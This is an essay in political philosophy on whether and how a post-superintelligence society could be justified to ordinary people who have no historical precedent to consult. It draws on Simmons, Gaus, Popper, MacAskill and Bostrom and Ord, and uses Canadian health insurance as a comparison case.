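# Justifying a Post-Superintelligence Society to Ordinary People Without Historical Precedent

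## What has to be justified, and what historical precedent normally contributes

Superintelligence is an artificial system, or a group of them, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. A post-superintelligence order is a proposed set of institutions, distribution of power and way of life for a society with superintelligence. Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to make such proposals in earnest. Unlike most political reformers, they cannot point to an example, because nobody has ever lived in a society of this kind.

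Suppose a payroll clerk in her thirties reads that within her lifetime machines will do most of the work people are now paid for, including hers, and much of the work of government, from setting taxes to deciding benefit claims. She asks why she should accept this. If the proposal were a pension scheme, she could look at how pensioners live in a country that already has it. But no existing society is built around superintelligence, so she has no comparable example to examine.

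Proposals differ in what she would have to accept. Some writers describe a finished ideal, a society good enough to keep. Others want an open-ended stage from which people could still reach many good futures (William MacAskill's "viatopia"), or a choice among many societies that people may join and leave (Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia"). Still others propose handover, giving AI systems positions of governing authority. Some of the people building the technology have offered nothing definite. MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, complained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that companies aim to build AI as good as humans with no picture of how humans and trillions of AI beings would live together. He called the vision "a void", and admitted that he had no idea what the good society would look like either.

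### Three separate claims

The clerk's question combines three possible objections. She may doubt that the order would be good to live in. She may think it would be good but doubt that moving to it is worth the risk. Or she may accept both points and ask who gave anyone the right to bring it about.

The risk of moving to a post-superintelligence society needs its own justification because the transition might be so fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while human deliberation and institutional timetables would hardly speed up. The paper illustrates this by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed, so that three months pass between the launch of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima,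 and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. It concludes that people would have to make consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, but not that fast progress is worse than slow progress. Someone who thinks the resulting society would be splendid could still reasonably reject such a fast transition.

Whether anyone has the right to bring the order about is a question of legitimacy, meaning an institution's right to rule particular people, as distinct from the quality of its results. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the political philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes legitimacy from justification. On his account, justifying an institution means rebutting objections to it, whether comparative (another arrangement would be better) or non-comparative (this arrangement does wrong). A defender justifies the state by showing that some realizable type of state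 is morally permissible and preferable to every feasible way of living without one. Legitimacy is a moral right that a given state holds over given people to be the only body that imposes binding duties on them, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they refuse. For John Locke, whose view Simmons develops, only their free consent creates this right.

Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient and generous and have delighted customers, but this does not entitle it to sign up a stranger and bill her. An AI-run administration might likewise treat the clerk better than any previous government, but its builders would still need a further ground for placing her under it. They would also still need to justify the order itself. On Simmons's reading of Locke, nobody can bind herself by consenting to an immoral arrangement, so a defender has to show that the order is acceptable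 before anyone's agreement to it can count.

Many philosophers reject such a sharp distinction. Immanuel Kant held that people can enjoy their rights only under a common system of law, so everyone has a duty to enter civil society. He thought the same argument binds each person to the state she lives in. John Rawls called political power legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials reasonable citizens might be expected to endorse. On either view, a good enough argument for a type of state also gives each state of that type its authority. Simmons replies that what people ought to choose differs in moral weight from what they have chosen and cannot substitute for it. In any case, the Kantian argument looks hard to make for a post-superintelligence order. It depends on the claim that people need the state in order to respect one another's rights. A defender of the new order would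 have to show that they also need superintelligent administration for this, when many existing states already serve that purpose tolerably well.

Legitimacy similarly differs from what AI researchers call alignment. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that alignment concerns whether a system has the right objectives and behaves safely, while legitimacy concerns what right anyone has to set and enforce those objectives. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore face a crisis of legitimacy. Abiri's evidence is that social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet publics still asked why a handful of firms should control what they see. This example is weaker than the distinction it supports, because Abiri also describes the platforms as too concerned with profit for people to believe that they act in the public interest, so they are a poor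 example of an aligned system. They do show that people may not accept a system's authority even when they find it useful.

By legitimacy, Abiri means acceptance, a widespread belief among the governed that those in power exercise it rightfully. This usage comes from the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought that people believe in an order because it has lasted a long time, because they have faith in its rulers, or because they trust its legality. The first reason cannot support a post-superintelligence society, because no such society has ever existed.

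Simmons thinks legitimacy should not be measured by belief, since a state could then raise its own legitimacy by indoctrinating its subjects. Abiri reports a finding from China that gives this objection some support. Legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made respondents more inclined to see even online censorship as legitimate. A superintelligence good at persuasion could presumably influence people's beliefs more effectively, so the clerk has reason to want more than evidence that people like her have been persuaded. But Abiri's main point, that serving people's aims does not give a system the right to rule them, also holds under Simmons's stricter definition of legitimacy.

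### Actual people and idealised people

Public justification means defending an arrangement with reasons that the people who must live under it could themselves accept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a coercive law *L* is justified for a public *P* exactly when every member *i* has sufficient reason *Rᵢ* to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when some considerations favour it and none defeat it. The subscript allows reasons to differ between members, so the clerk might endorse a social order for the free time and her brother for the medicine. Many theorists, however, insist on reasons that everyone can share. The test is severe because a law fails it if even one member lacks sufficient reason to endorse the law.

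Much then depends on whether the theorist imagines the members as actual people with their present beliefs, such as a clerk who has read two articles about AI and distrusts the firms involved, or as idealised versions of the same people, who are well informed, reason well and are willing to live with others on fair terms. Most theorists prefer the idealised public. Actual people, as the philosopher Gerald Gaus noted, withhold assent out of obstinacy, laziness or confusion, and it seems wrong for this to settle what is justified.

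The philosopher Jonathan Quong, quoted on the group blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018), describes a dilemma about how far to idealise the people to whom rules must be justified. If the theorist idealises them only slightly, even rules against race and sex discrimination may lack justification. If the theorist idealises them heavily, it becomes unclear in what sense the rules are justifiable to the real people who must obey them, who may see no reason to care what cleverer and calmer versions of themselves would accept. Some theorists settle for moderate idealisation, which credits people with adequate but far from perfect information and reasoning.

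The dilemma is harder when the society has no precedent. Idealising people largely means giving them facts they lack. For a health reform those facts exist, such as costs, waiting times and death rates, but many of the facts relevant to a post-superintelligence order do not exist yet. The theorist can either leave the idealised clerk nearly as ignorant as the real one or credit her with knowledge that no living person has, in which case nobody can tell the real clerk what her idealised counterpart knows.

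### What a neighbour's example supplies

A precedent is a past or present society similar enough to a proposed one to serve as evidence about it. Canada's provinces, for example, adopted public health insurance one after another. According to the Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan, the scheme began in that province on 1 July 1962, federal funding followed on 1 July 1968, and the other provinces and territories joined over the next four years. A voter in neighbouring Manitoba in 1968 could therefore look at how the scheme had worked in Saskatchewan for six years.

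Most plainly, Saskatchewan gave her evidence that public insurance could work. Simmons asks a defender of the state for a realizable type of state, and the easiest way to show that a type is realizable is to point to an instance of it. He adds that the justification grows stronger the more the defensible types resemble past or existing states. His opponents are anarchists, who can accept a defence of an imaginary state and still reject every real one. The payroll clerk, by contrast, has a real state whose faults she knows, and hears a defence of one that exists only on paper.

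Governments use this kind of evidence too. In *Learning From Others*, Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet (2009) studied how 19 wealthy countries came to pay hospitals a fixed sum for each type of patient instead of reimbursing them after treatment. A country was more likely to switch when its existing system was failing and when experience abroad suggested that the reform kept public health spending under control. The researchers had expected the influence of foreign experience to fade over time, but it grew. They also cite earlier work which found that governments heeded foreign evidence about shrinking the public sector only when it matched what they already believed.

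Saskatchewan also showed the Manitoban what life under the scheme was like. She could drive across the border, sit in a waiting room and ask a cousin what a visit to the doctor cost. Under Abiri's principle of familiarity, this matters apart from any proof of success, because people need to be able to recognise, anticipate and navigate the way they are governed. The people of Saskatchewan had no such example in 1962, and many feared the scheme would go badly. The province's doctors went on strike. Parks Canada's *The Saskatchewan Doctors' Strike of 1962 National Historic Event* records that women who worried about losing access to care led the formation of "Keep Our Doctors" committees, and that about 4,000 people converged on the capital to protest. The strike ended on 23 July with an agreement that protected doctors' autonomy and let them choose how they would be paid, and the agreement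 became a model for the scheme's expansion. Manitobans could therefore look at the scheme after its worst dispute had been settled.

Finally, precedent can help people decide whether to trust those proposing a change. A voter who cannot assess a health bill has to assess the politicians promoting it, who want her vote. Another country's record gives her evidence that does not come from them. Linos (2011), in *Diffusion through Democracy*, argues that foreign models can shift voters' positions and so give politicians an electoral reason to copy those models. Her later book, which Aydin (2015) reviews, tested the idea on representative samples of Americans. Respondents tended to favour health reform when they were first told that most other Western governments provide health insurance. The effect was stronger among people who knew little about the subject and among Republicans, who were more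 sceptical of the reform. Spanish and Greek politicians likewise cited advanced European countries when they proposed national health services.

Some of this persuasive power has little to do with evidence. Voters respond to examples from countries that are large, rich and culturally close, so politicians cite those countries rather than the most successful ones or the ones with similar conditions. People promoting a policy also choose which example to cite. So some of the reassurance lost when there is no precedent was never very well founded.

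A good precedent also does not guarantee adoption. Beland, Medrano and Rocco (2018), in *Federalism and the Politics of Bottom‐Up Social Policy Diffusion*, trace the 2010 US federal health law directly to the Massachusetts reform of 2006. Quebec's subsidised child care similarly shaped Canada's federal debate, but the attempt to build a national system on it failed.

### Without the neighbour

Suppose that no place, including Saskatchewan, had ever tried public insurance. The Manitoban would have economic arguments that the scheme should work, a description of it by people who wanted her support, and their word that the description was fair. The clerk is in roughly the same position, except that her case concerns nearly every institution at once.

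Even Saskatchewan had more precedent to draw on than the clerk has. Britain had run its National Health Service since 1948, and Lord Taylor, the mediator who helped settle the strike, had worked on setting up the service. The party in power had also run public hospital insurance in the province for about fifteen years, so voters had a partial trial at home and could inspect the party's record.

Perhaps a small society could go first with superintelligence while others watched. Canada's provinces took ten years, from 1962 to 1972, to follow Saskatchewan's lead on public medical insurance. If *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is right about the pace, a century of technological change would happen in that time, and the pilot's lessons would be about machines long out of date. Saskatchewan could also have repealed its law, while some of the decisions about superintelligence would be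 very hard to undo. This reasoning depends on the forecast. If change comes slowly, pilot societies could supply real precedents, and the clerk's position would improve a good deal.

A missing precedent most weakens the claims that the order would be good and that the move is worth the risk. It can also weaken the claim to legitimacy. Well-run clinics in Saskatchewan never gave anyone a right to enrol Manitobans, but a precedent can inform people's consent. Simmons holds that consent binds only when it is free and informed, and a person who agrees to a society that nobody has seen has very little information.

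## How reliably people can judge a society unlike any they know

People with no precedent to consult can still try to predict how a new society would work, using economics, history and what they know of other people. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus argued that people judge societies like their own far more reliably than societies unlike it, and called this the neighbourhood constraint.

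The argument grew out of a dispute over whether reformers need a picture of a perfectly just society. The economist Amartya Sen thought they did not, because we can compare two reforms without describing perfect justice, just as we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain. Simmons replied that a climber who only walks uphill may finish on a minor peak, so anyone who wants to reach perfect justice has to know where it lies. Gaus then asked what the landscape would have to be like for Simmons to be right, according to the reconstruction of the debate in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens, 2017).

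### Gaus's model

The model starts with a set of possible "social worlds", including the present society and the ideal one. Each world has features that matter for justice, such as how it distributes income or who holds which rights. A theorist scores each world by predicting how these features would work together and evaluating the result by some standard of justice. The theorist separately judges how similar the worlds' features are and turns those judgements into distances. In the mountain comparison, a world's score is its altitude, and the distances determine its position on the map.

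In a reply to his critics, Gaus imagines a society that must decide how to handle public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D), so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible worlds, each described by four letters in that order. The society is currently {BMMM}, where officials decide on public goods and markets handle everything else. A democratic socialist gives this world 50 points for justice and gives 100 to her ideal, {DMDD}, which leaves only private goods to the market.

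Putting public goods to a vote, {DMMM}, would make the society more like her ideal. But while markets still set incomes, the rich might dominate the vote, and justice might fall to 40. Letting officials set incomes, {BMBM}, might raise justice to 60, but she regards rule by experts as a move away from self-government. She therefore has to choose between more justice now and a society closer to her ideal.

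This conflict depends on how she measures similarity. {BMMM} and {BMBM} each differ from the ideal in three letters, so a simple count would put them equally far from it. Gaus accepts that someone else might see {BMBM} as a step towards the ideal, and that person would have no such conflict.

The 100 for the ideal is the least trustworthy number in the example. Social scientists have mostly studied societies in which markets supply private goods and, along with some bureaucracy, set incomes, so they have little basis for predicting a world in which voters set everyone's income and assign everyone's job. Gaus expects that people who got partway there would drastically revise their view of the ideal.

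Institutions are hard to predict because they affect one another. Gaus represents this with a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which K is the number of other parts of a system that influence what each part contributes. If K is zero, each reform has its own separate effect, and a society that keeps making improvements will reach the best arrangement. If every part influences every other, knowing one social world's score doesn't help predict the scores of the worlds most like it. Between these extremes, the landscape of possible worlds has several peaks, each better than the worlds around it, and nearby worlds have similar scores while distant worlds may not. Gaus concludes that a reformer would need to know where the ideal is only in this intermediate case.

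When institutions affect one another, each reform makes people's experience of the old ones less useful for judging the new society. In a hypothetical society with 20 institutions, suppose each one's contribution to justice depends on itself and on four others picked at random. Reforming one institution leaves, on average, 75% of the contributions unchanged. Reforming three leaves about 40% unchanged, and reforming ten leaves less than 2%, so almost nothing that people learned about how their old institutions performed would still apply.

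A post-superintelligence order would change most institutions at once and add a way of running them that nobody has observed. If allocation by a superintelligent system becomes a fourth option alongside markets, bureaucracies and votes, Gaus's four matters give 256 possible worlds instead of 81, and each of the 175 additional worlds uses the new option for at least one matter.

People might hope to see further by pooling their predictions. Wiens lists a result called the diversity prediction theorem among the main steps of Gaus's argument. If *sᵢ* is each person's prediction, *c* the average prediction and *θ* the true value, then

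(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*sᵢ* − *θ*)² − average of (*sᵢ* − *c*)².

The squared error of a group's average prediction equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the predictions. Imagine three forecasters who score a proposed society at 10, 40 and 70. If the true score is 40, their errors cancel and the group is right. If the true score is −20, the average individual squared error is 4,200, and subtracting the spread of 600 still leaves a group squared error of 3,600. Forecasters who all learned about society from the same world could easily err in the same direction. Gaus adds that a more varied group will also disagree more about which worlds are near and which is ideal.

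### The Choice

The neighbourhood constraint leads to what Gaus calls "the Choice". When the best nearby reform leads away from the ideal, people often have to choose between making a fairly certain local improvement and pursuing a much less certain ideal that would be even better.

According to the writer Will Wilkinson, quoted in a reader's comment on Holbo (2016), *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, revolutionary communists knew they faced this choice. They fought the gradual reforms that led to European social democracy because, although they could see that the reforms improved workers' lives, they feared that contented workers would settle for a system that was still unjust.

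This example uses illustrative numbers to work out how confident someone would need to be before choosing the distant society. The payroll clerk's country can adopt a local reform, such as a better retraining scheme, that gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing. On average, the reform is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. The country can instead adopt the distant society, which gains 40 points with probability *p* and otherwise loses 30. On average, that is worth 40*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 30 points, which is more than 9 only if *p* exceeds 39/70, or about 0.56.

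Now suppose people can reverse the change if it goes badly, so failure means a loss of only 5 points. The distant order is then worth 45*p* − 5, and *p* only has to exceed 14/45, about 0.31. More generally, if failure means a loss of *L* points, the threshold is (9 + *L*)/(40 + *L*).

| Points lost if the distant order fails | Probability of success it needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.56 |
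| 100 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |

Gaus would object that nobody can supply a value for *p*. He uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. He thinks people have only "hunches, hopes and dreams" about societies outside the neighbourhood, so the 40 and the 30 would be guesses as well.

The example still shows how much the clerk needs to know. Suppose that after listening to honest experts, she can conclude only that *p* is between 0.35 and 0.75. If the change is irreversible, the threshold of 0.56 is inside that range, so she cannot decide. If people can reverse it with a loss of 5, the threshold of 0.31 is below the whole range, so the distant order is the better bet even on her most pessimistic estimate. A precedent would have helped her by narrowing the range, but reversibility lets her decide without that and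 also limits how much she can lose.

Gaus's example of sensible risk-taking is a manufacturer deciding how to assign its research teams. It should put most of them to work on small changes to an existing product, because it can tell quickly whether those are improvements. It may also fund a few teams to try radical designs whose prospects nobody can estimate. It can afford this because a failed design usually costs no more than the team's budget.

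Reversibility is only a partial substitute for precedent because the clerk also has to predict whether the reversal would work. If there is only an even chance that it would, the average loss from failure is 17.5 points and the threshold rises to about 0.46, which is within her range again. After twenty years of AI-run tax offices, there may be nobody left who can run one. The people or systems in charge may also deny that anything has failed. A right to go back also doesn't tell her beforehand what living in the new society would be like, the way a visit to Saskatchewan could tell a Manitoban about life there.

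Small reforms can be irreversible too. Dufek and Mencl (2021) warn in *Na cestě k ideálu* ("On the Way to the Ideal") that a society which always takes the next available improvement may cross a point from which it cannot return. Each decision to hand one more public office to an AI system might look like a good local reform, but together these decisions might still produce a society very unlike any that people know.

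### Objections to the model

Several philosophers think that Gaus's model misrepresents how people reason about ideal societies. Wiens agrees that distant societies are hard to predict, but objects that the comparison with mountains draws attention to how we might reach the highest peak and away from how anyone shows that it is the highest. Gaus's model gives each world a score without showing how anyone arrives at it. Wiens proposes to model this reasoning as a search for the best option, in which we start with a set of possible worlds, rule out those that break certain assumptions about people or technology, and rank the rest by stated principles. Gaus replies that such a ranking leaves out how similar the worlds are, and so cannot represent the problem of getting from one to another. He also doubts that anyone can list all the options.

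Wiens's objection matters even more for a post-superintelligence order. The clerk can ask who decided that the order would gain 40 points, by what standard, and which worlds its supporters ruled out before they ranked the rest. An order might be the best of all those in which superintelligent systems do what their designers intended without being a good one to aim for, because the systems might not behave that way.

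Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, makes the more basic criticism that Gaus never shows why anyone should want an ideal that works the way the model describes. He also argues that no contemporary theory of justice works that way. In his view, even libertarians such as Nozick, who care so much about their ideal minimal state, consider only how far a society is from that state and have no separate measure of its justice.

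If Stone is right, Gaus has refuted a position that few philosophers hold. The neighbourhood constraint still applies, because it concerns what people can predict, and superintelligence could take the clerk into an unfamiliar society whether or not anyone was pursuing an ideal. Some proposals for such a society are also closer to Gaus's target than Rawls's theory is, since their authors describe a destination and want people to start moving towards it.

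Other critics accept Gaus's model but deny that reformers often face the Choice between making a local improvement and pursuing the ideal. Neufeld and Watson defend followers of Rawls in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*. They note that Gaus's historical examples are mainly communist movements, and they describe a different route to an ideal. Citizens begin with particular injustices and propose remedies that others could accept, which in the United States might include public funding of election campaigns, universal health care and limits on inherited wealth. Because the remedies have to be compatible, some citizens end up describing a whole society in which all of them are in force. Each reform is a local improvement that also seems to bring the ideal closer.

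Gaus answers that reforms can be compatible and still interact badly. This is a fair point, but he does not identify any reform on Neufeld and Watson's list that would take a society away from Rawls's ideal, which is what they ask for. Their defence seems persuasive to me for reforms of this kind, but it helps less with superintelligence. Citizens can assess universal health care because other countries have it, and they can adopt it without changing everything else. Supporters of a post-superintelligence order could use the same defence only if they could divide the transition into steps that people can judge one at a time.

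Räikkä (2017) argues in *Gaus on Ideal Justice* that many apparent conflicts between modest and ambitious goals have practical solutions. He imagines a school principal who sets up one committee to eradicate bullying and another to handle the cases that occur in the meantime. Her budget is too small for both, and both fail. With more money she could have pursued both aims, even though the failure makes it look as though she should have picked one. In another case, one group tries to outlaw a religious sect's mistreatment of children while another works to soften it. The second group's success reduces public pressure for a ban. Räikkä thinks the groups should have coordinated.

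Räikkä leaves open whether the same holds for larger social ideals. Dufek and Mencl reply that his solution assumes people already agree on how to evaluate a society, whereas Gaus starts from their disagreement about this. The principal's two committees agreed that bullying was bad, but people disagree about whether a life without paid work would be a liberation or a loss, and more funding will not settle that. Räikkä's advice still applies to preparation, since a government can improve unemployment insurance while it funds research into institutions for a world with superintelligence. It does not apply to an irreversible commitment, which a government must either make or postpone.

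Räikkä reports that the philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a mistake to test a theory of justice by whether people can put it to practical use. In Estlund's view, a description of a just society might be true even if nobody should try to build that society. Most others in this debate assume that a theory of justice should be of practical use. Gaus, for example, held that thinking about justice means thinking about what kind of society we should move toward. Dufek and Mencl agree with Gaus, and add that Estlund ultimately wants ideals to guide action too.

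Estlund may be right about what justice is, but that gives little support to anyone who wants to build a post-superintelligence order. The clerk faces a practical proposal, so she needs to know what would happen if people tried to carry it out. On his view, though, she can know without a forecast that some arrangements would be unjust however well they worked.

All these objections assume that the present society will still be there if people decline to move. A commenter on Holbo's post questioned this, suggesting that if the mountain you are standing on lies on a fault line and is about to collapse, it might make sense to go down into the valley even when you can barely see the next peak.

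This objection is stronger for superintelligence than for most political ideals, because companies may build the technology whatever the clerk prefers. Suppose there is an even chance that the present society will lose 20 points even if it adopts the local reform. The local option is then worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.5 points, and an irreversible distant order needs only a 0.35 probability of success to match it, instead of 0.56.

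But anyone who predicts that the present society will collapse is also predicting unfamiliar conditions. As the same reader noted, revolutionary socialists did this when they claimed that laws of history doomed capitalism. The clerk should therefore want as much evidence for the collapse as for the benefits of the new order, particularly when the same people make both claims. The prospect of collapse also wouldn't show that any particular replacement is the right one, since it might equally be a reason to delay the technology or strengthen existing institutions.

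### Popper and the record of past utopias

Karl Popper had reached similar conclusions about seventy years earlier, and Gaus named the "Open Society" he favored in tribute to him. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted utopian with piecemeal social engineering. A utopian engineer first settles on a blueprint for a whole society and then works towards it. A piecemeal engineer looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and tries to remedy them one at a time.

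Popper gave several reasons for preferring piecemeal reform. People agree more readily about what is making them suffer than about what an ideal life would be. A plan for a single institution, such as health insurance, is fairly simple, and if it goes wrong the damage is limited and people can correct it. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding a whole society also takes so long and causes so much hardship that its leaders learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have revealed their mistakes. By the time they finish, the next generation may not want what they have built.

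China's Great Leap Forward went wrong in much the way Popper feared. In 1958 the government reorganised farming across the country into large communes within months. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and the campaign continued. The resulting famine killed tens of millions of people. Robert Owen's cooperative village of New Harmony, which opened in Indiana in 1825, also failed within about two years, but its members were free to leave.

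MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that many written utopias now look like dystopias. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers censor poetry and take the guardians' children to be raised in common. In Thomas More's *Utopia*, households keep slaves and citizens need permission to travel. MacAskill infers that any utopia designed today would probably look abhorrent to wiser descendants.

In Gaus's terms, a utopian can be wrong about how to score a world or about how it would work. The written utopias are evidence of the first error, and the attempted ones are evidence of the second. Nobody built More's island, so its poor reputation shows only that his standard of a good society differs from ours. The Great Leap Forward shows a failure of prediction, because its planners expected larger harvests and would themselves have counted a famine as a failure. A new proposal could contain both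 errors.

This record is a reason for caution even when someone cannot find the flaw in a blueprint, since supporters of earlier blueprints could not find the flaws in theirs. But it does not show that every large change fails. People tend to stop calling an idea utopian once it succeeds, as happened with the abolition of slavery and votes for women, so a list of famous utopias overrepresents failures. The leaders in the communist cases also held unchecked power, often after a war or revolution, and this may explain the disasters better than how much the new society differed from the old. The record is therefore strongest as evidence against proposals that concentrate power and silence critics.

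### Whether speed refutes Popper

MacAskill agrees with Popper about utopias but thinks piecemeal reform is not enough. During a transition to superintelligence, he argues, people will face many huge problems at once and will need some way of ranking them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. If they only deal with the next urgent problem, they may take short-term gains at the expense of the long term. He proposes aiming instead for an open-ended goal he calls "viatopia".

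Popper did have a ranking, since he told reformers to begin with the greatest and most urgent evils. A government can use that rule to choose between relieving a famine and building more parks, but the rule does not settle MacAskill's example, in which disease is killing people now, while a catastrophe caused by AI might kill far more people or might never happen. Ranking the two requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and the neighbourhood constraint makes that estimate unreliable. MacAskill has therefore found a gap in Popper's method, although his own ranking would also depend on uncertain predictions. It would require less prediction than a blueprint does, because he only has to predict which conditions would help people to choose well later.

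Rapid change is a more serious problem for Popper's piecemeal reform, which depends on having time to see what one change has done before making the next. The Manitobans watched Saskatchewan for six years. If technology advanced ten times as fast, an equally timely review would have to finish in about seven months. Reforms introduced one by one would pile up before anyone had checked them. In the invented society of 20 institutions, ten unreviewed reforms would have much the same effect as a revolution, even if nobody planned one.

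A fast transition would also make blueprints less reliable, because a utopian planner would have less time to notice mistakes and the technology would keep changing. So speed strengthens Popper's case against utopian engineering, but it also makes his alternative, piecemeal engineering, harder to carry out. AI might speed up the reviews too, but people would then be relying on AI systems to judge how well AI systems were governing.

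Popper's method could still work wherever people can carry out reforms more slowly than the technology advances. A government might let an AI system recommend decisions on benefit claims in one region while officials continued to decide claims elsewhere. It could then compare the results, and if the trial went badly, it would still have staff who knew how to do the work. A government that feared falling behind faster rivals might be unwilling to wait, and in that case it would need an agreement with them before it could reform piecemeal.

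## Whether unease about an unfamiliar society counts against it

Many people who read about a post-superintelligence society dislike it before they form a view on whether it would work. A payroll clerk may recoil from a life without paid work, or from a tax office with nobody in it. Her reaction could reflect a real fault in the proposal or only its strangeness.

### The argument from ancestors

Some writers think unease about an unfamiliar society proves little, because our ancestors would have felt it about ours. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Eutopia is Scary*, imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved but still be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". Yudkowsky infers that a good future would shock us too if we arrived in it without time to adapt. Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, likewise says that much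 of the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago.

The argument has four steps:

1. People from the past would find the present horrifying.
2. The present is nevertheless better than the past.
3. So people can find a society horrifying even though it is better than their own.
4. So our horror at a proposed society is weak evidence that it would be worse.

The people who claim that the present is better grew up in it and learned its values. This would be a serious problem if Franklin had to adopt modern values before he could agree, but he could have welcomed some changes by the standards he already held. One is the end of smallpox, which killed his four-year-old son in 1736. Other changes are harder to defend this way. Karnofsky notes that many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters do in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and contented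 society. He thinks these changes have done more good than harm, partly because people who want to be monogamous still can be. Many of Franklin's contemporaries would have disagreed, and reporting how people feel about it today would not refute them.

Horror is also sometimes accurate. A Berliner of 1913 who saw the Berlin of 1943 would have been right to be appalled. Yudkowsky himself warns against inferring that an idea is right because it shocks people, and he thinks most possible changes to a society would make it worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten proposed unfamiliar societies would be better than ours, and that the clerk would recoil from 80% of the better ones and 95% of the worse ones. When she recoils from a particular proposal, the probability that it is better falls only from 10% to about 8.6%. The argument is right that her horror adds very little, but she already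 had good reason to doubt the proposal.

The changes since Franklin's time also came gradually. Karnofsky thinks someone who lived through all 300 years might feel fine about the result, and he calls it "entirely justified" for someone who hasn't gone through such a process to resist a very different world. Gradual change lets people get used to new arrangements, but they might get used to bad ones too. It also lets them try things and give up the ones that go badly, which is a better reason to trust what remains. In a transition as fast as the one MacAskill expects, people might get used to a new society without having had the chance to reject its worst parts.

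For a story, Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world that would offend his own sensibilities. He got rid of science textbooks, for instance, and made it rude to discuss science in public, because that would spoil other people's pleasure in working things out. After a while he began to think that abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. His first reaction may have been a prejudice, but people may also come to like almost any society that they imagine in enough detail, and he advised against picturing one's ideal future too closely.

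### The reversal tests

The clerk could try to find out whether her unease is a bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and 58% of those with unreliable service chose to keep their cheaper option. Fewer than 6% of each group chose the service the other group had.

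Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks increasing it would be bad, she should ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she thinks so, she is claiming the present level is better than slightly higher or lower levels. Only a few levels can have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them. Bostrom and Ord conclude that she needs to explain why it is, and that if she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

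Their main example is human intelligence. Many people think safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences, but almost nobody thinks lowering it would have good ones. The clerk could apply the same test to her working hours. Suppose she works 38 hours a week and thinks a society with a 31-hour week would be worse. She should then ask whether a 45-hour week would be better and, if not, why 38 hours happens to be about right.

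Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of changing can be a good reason to keep things as they are, as it might be for the United States in not adopting the metric system. They also see little point in making everyone four inches taller, since people would have to alter buildings, vehicles and clothes for no obvious benefit. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes the genetic enhancement of children, may pass their reversal test because he seems to think that parents already control too much about their children.

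The double reversal test is a response to people who appeal to such costs. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists offer a permanent therapy that raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and people accept it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. People would therefore be accepting the same increase in intelligence that they would have rejected if scientists had offered the therapy before the poisoning.

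The clerk's working week can go through the same stages. Suppose an ageing population would force everyone to work 45 hours, and people introduce machines that save seven hours, which keeps the week at 38. Decades later the population is younger and the week is about to fall to 31. If the clerk would not destroy the machines to keep the week at 38, she has a reason to think that introducing them today would be good.

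This reasoning supports a 31-hour week much better than it supports a society without paid work. Bostrom and Ord say that their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because the best level is more likely to fall within a wide range than a narrow one. The ideal working week could easily lie between zero and 38 hours. Some features of a post-superintelligence order also have no opposite change to consider. AI systems hold almost no governing authority now, so the clerk cannot usefully ask whether they should hold less. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

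To answer worries about risk, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music, so it would have greatly underestimated the benefits, but it could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either. Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. But the clerk still has to estimate both, and the neighbourhood constraint makes her estimates unreliable for such a distant society.

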